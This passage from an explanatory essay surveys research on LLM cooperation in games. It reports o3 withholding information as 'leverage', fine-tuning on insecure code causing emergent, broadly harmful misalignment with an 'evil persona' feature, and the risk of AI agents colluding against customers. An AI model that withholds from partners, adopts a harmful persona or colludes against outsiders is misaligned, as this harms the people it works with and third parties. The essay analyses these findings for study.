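To find out why some groups did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request and the agents had to ask for information and submit their work.

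| Model | Normal game | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini had trouble with the work itself, but o3 did nearly perfect work when it was sure to get answers, so its failure was in not answering others. Its private notes suggest that some of this was deliberate. Yadav and colleagues found that 39 percent of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agent lost nothing by sharing.

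The case of o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95 percent of requests truthfully in the normal game, but its output fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made the requests. Unwillingness to share wouldn't easily explain that drop on its own. The model may have received more automatic requests than it could handle, so part of what was classed as failure to cooperate could be due to overload.

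Most likely, o3 withheld information because it wrongly treated the situation as a negotiation, in which people often keep information back until they get something for it. Human text contains plenty of hard bargaining as well as generosity, and a model can learn to bargain this way where it makes no sense. Neither self-interest nor the instruction explains the withholding, since a payoff-maximiser would have been indifferent to sharing and the instruction favoured it.

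A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure, including the rule to send information to anyone who asks, raised its output by 83 percent. If o3 had been determined to sabotage the work, such small changes would presumably not have helped so much.

### Have the models lost their values?

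Much of the defection in *CoopEval* comes from the instruction to score points, and some of the difference between older and newer models arises because the newer ones calculate better. Prompt wording can also raise or lower cooperation by dozens of percentage points. The game studies therefore do not support the claim that reinforcement learning simply removes the kindness a model learned from text.

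Some results are still hard to explain unless training has given the models different inclinations. o1-mini free-rode without being given a goal and kept doing so when the game was presented as a story, and o3 withheld information for no gain. Both are OpenAI reasoning models, while Anthropic models with reasoning remained cooperative in several of the experiments. Since the developers chose different data and rewards, reinforcement learning may well reduce cooperation in some models and preserve it in others.

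The studies compare finished models, so they cannot show when this happens. To see cooperation erode, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training. Other experiments have changed a model's training and examined the results directly. They concern harmful answers rather than games, but they suggest that a small amount of training can affect a model's behavior very widely.

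### Whether good conduct is a general trait

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) that started this line of work. They fine-tuned models that already behaved well, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples, in this case answers containing code with security flaws. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic or harmful answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in a version of Qwen for programming.

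Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as teaching material, so the flaws alone did not cause it. A teacher who writes insecure code for a class is being helpful, unlike a programmer who slips it into someone's project. The models seem to have learned what the examples implied about the kind of character who would write them.

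Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied the effect with new narrow sets of harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) then asked why a model trained on only one kind of harmful answer does not learn to give only that kind.

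A model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but its training needs an extra constraint. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the work, describes training models on bad medical advice while penalising any change in their answers on other subjects. These models gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. Without the penalty, training tended to produce models that were harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues measured both solutions and found the general one more stable and more efficient.

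The two-weight model of the girl and her friend helps explain why. Let a be the weight for "give harmful advice" and b the weight for "the question is medical". The tendency to give harmful advice is a + b for a medical question and a for any other. Both weights start at 0, and training on medical questions raises them equally until their sum is 1. Each weight is then 1/2, so the model is half as inclined to give harmful advice about money as about medicine. A purely medical solution, with a = 0 and b = 1, fits the examples equally well but requires a larger change, since the squared changes add up to 1 instead of 1/2.

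The harm spreads further if the model already has a strong concept of a harmful person. Suppose that concept affects its answers three times as much as the medical one, so that its tendency to give harmful medical advice is 3a + b. Gradient descent then changes a three times as fast as b. When training stops, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, and the tendency to give harmful advice on other subjects is 0.9. The penalty on other answers works like the correction the girl received each time she saw her friend hurt and felt nothing. It pushes a back towards 0, so the harmful medical advice comes to depend mainly on b.

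There is some evidence for such a concept. One follow-up study listed in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found an internal feature for an "evil persona" that activates strongly in these models. A commenter on the team's earlier account suggested that a change of personality is simpler than a conditional rule because it applies to every question, whereas a model following a conditional rule also has to detect when the rule applies.

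*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different interpretation, in which narrow training erodes the good behaviour that developers had added. Both interpretations may be partly right. But a model that had only lost its later training should answer like a mixture of the people in its training text, most of whom are not evil. Soligo and colleagues describe the models' actual answers as stereotypically evil, which better fits a switch to a particular character.

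The result supports Pope's argument that the wish to be good is simple, since these models seem to learn general conduct more easily than conduct that applies only under certain conditions. But being bad in general is just as simple, so this kind of simplicity gives kindness no advantage, and which of the two a model learns depends on its training examples.

Training a model to be honest about its programming mistakes might make it more honest about everything, with little extra training. Rewarding a small amount of cheating in programming could likewise make it behave worse in areas that nobody thought to check. The experiments demonstrate only the harmful effect. The control models trained on secure code already behaved well, so there was little room to see an improvement.

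It is also unclear how far the effect extends. Some critics think people overstate its breadth, because some of the stronger results came from models trained on bad advice and tested on other requests for advice. The game studies give another reason for doubt. If one general trait governed good conduct, a model should cooperate about equally in similar games, but DeepSeek-V3 gave steadily in one public goods game and mostly kept its points in another. GPT-5.2 cooperated with generous partners for most of a game but always defected in the last round. A model might treat selfish play in a game the way it treats writing insecure code for a class, as something a decent character can do when the situation calls for it. In that case, free-riding in a game would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and training it to win games would not necessarily make it harmful.

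### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

A model that keeps its cooperative habits could still do harm. Two sellers who agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other. Suppose the agreement earns each seller 1 and costs their customers 3. A seller who cares about the other seller but not about the customers will keep to it. If she gives the customers half the weight of her own payoff, their loss counts as 1.5, which is more than she gains, so she will not keep to the agreement unless she also cares a good deal about the other seller.

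Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion for this reason, and Li and Shirado add that cooperation among people with bad intentions can worsen the damage.
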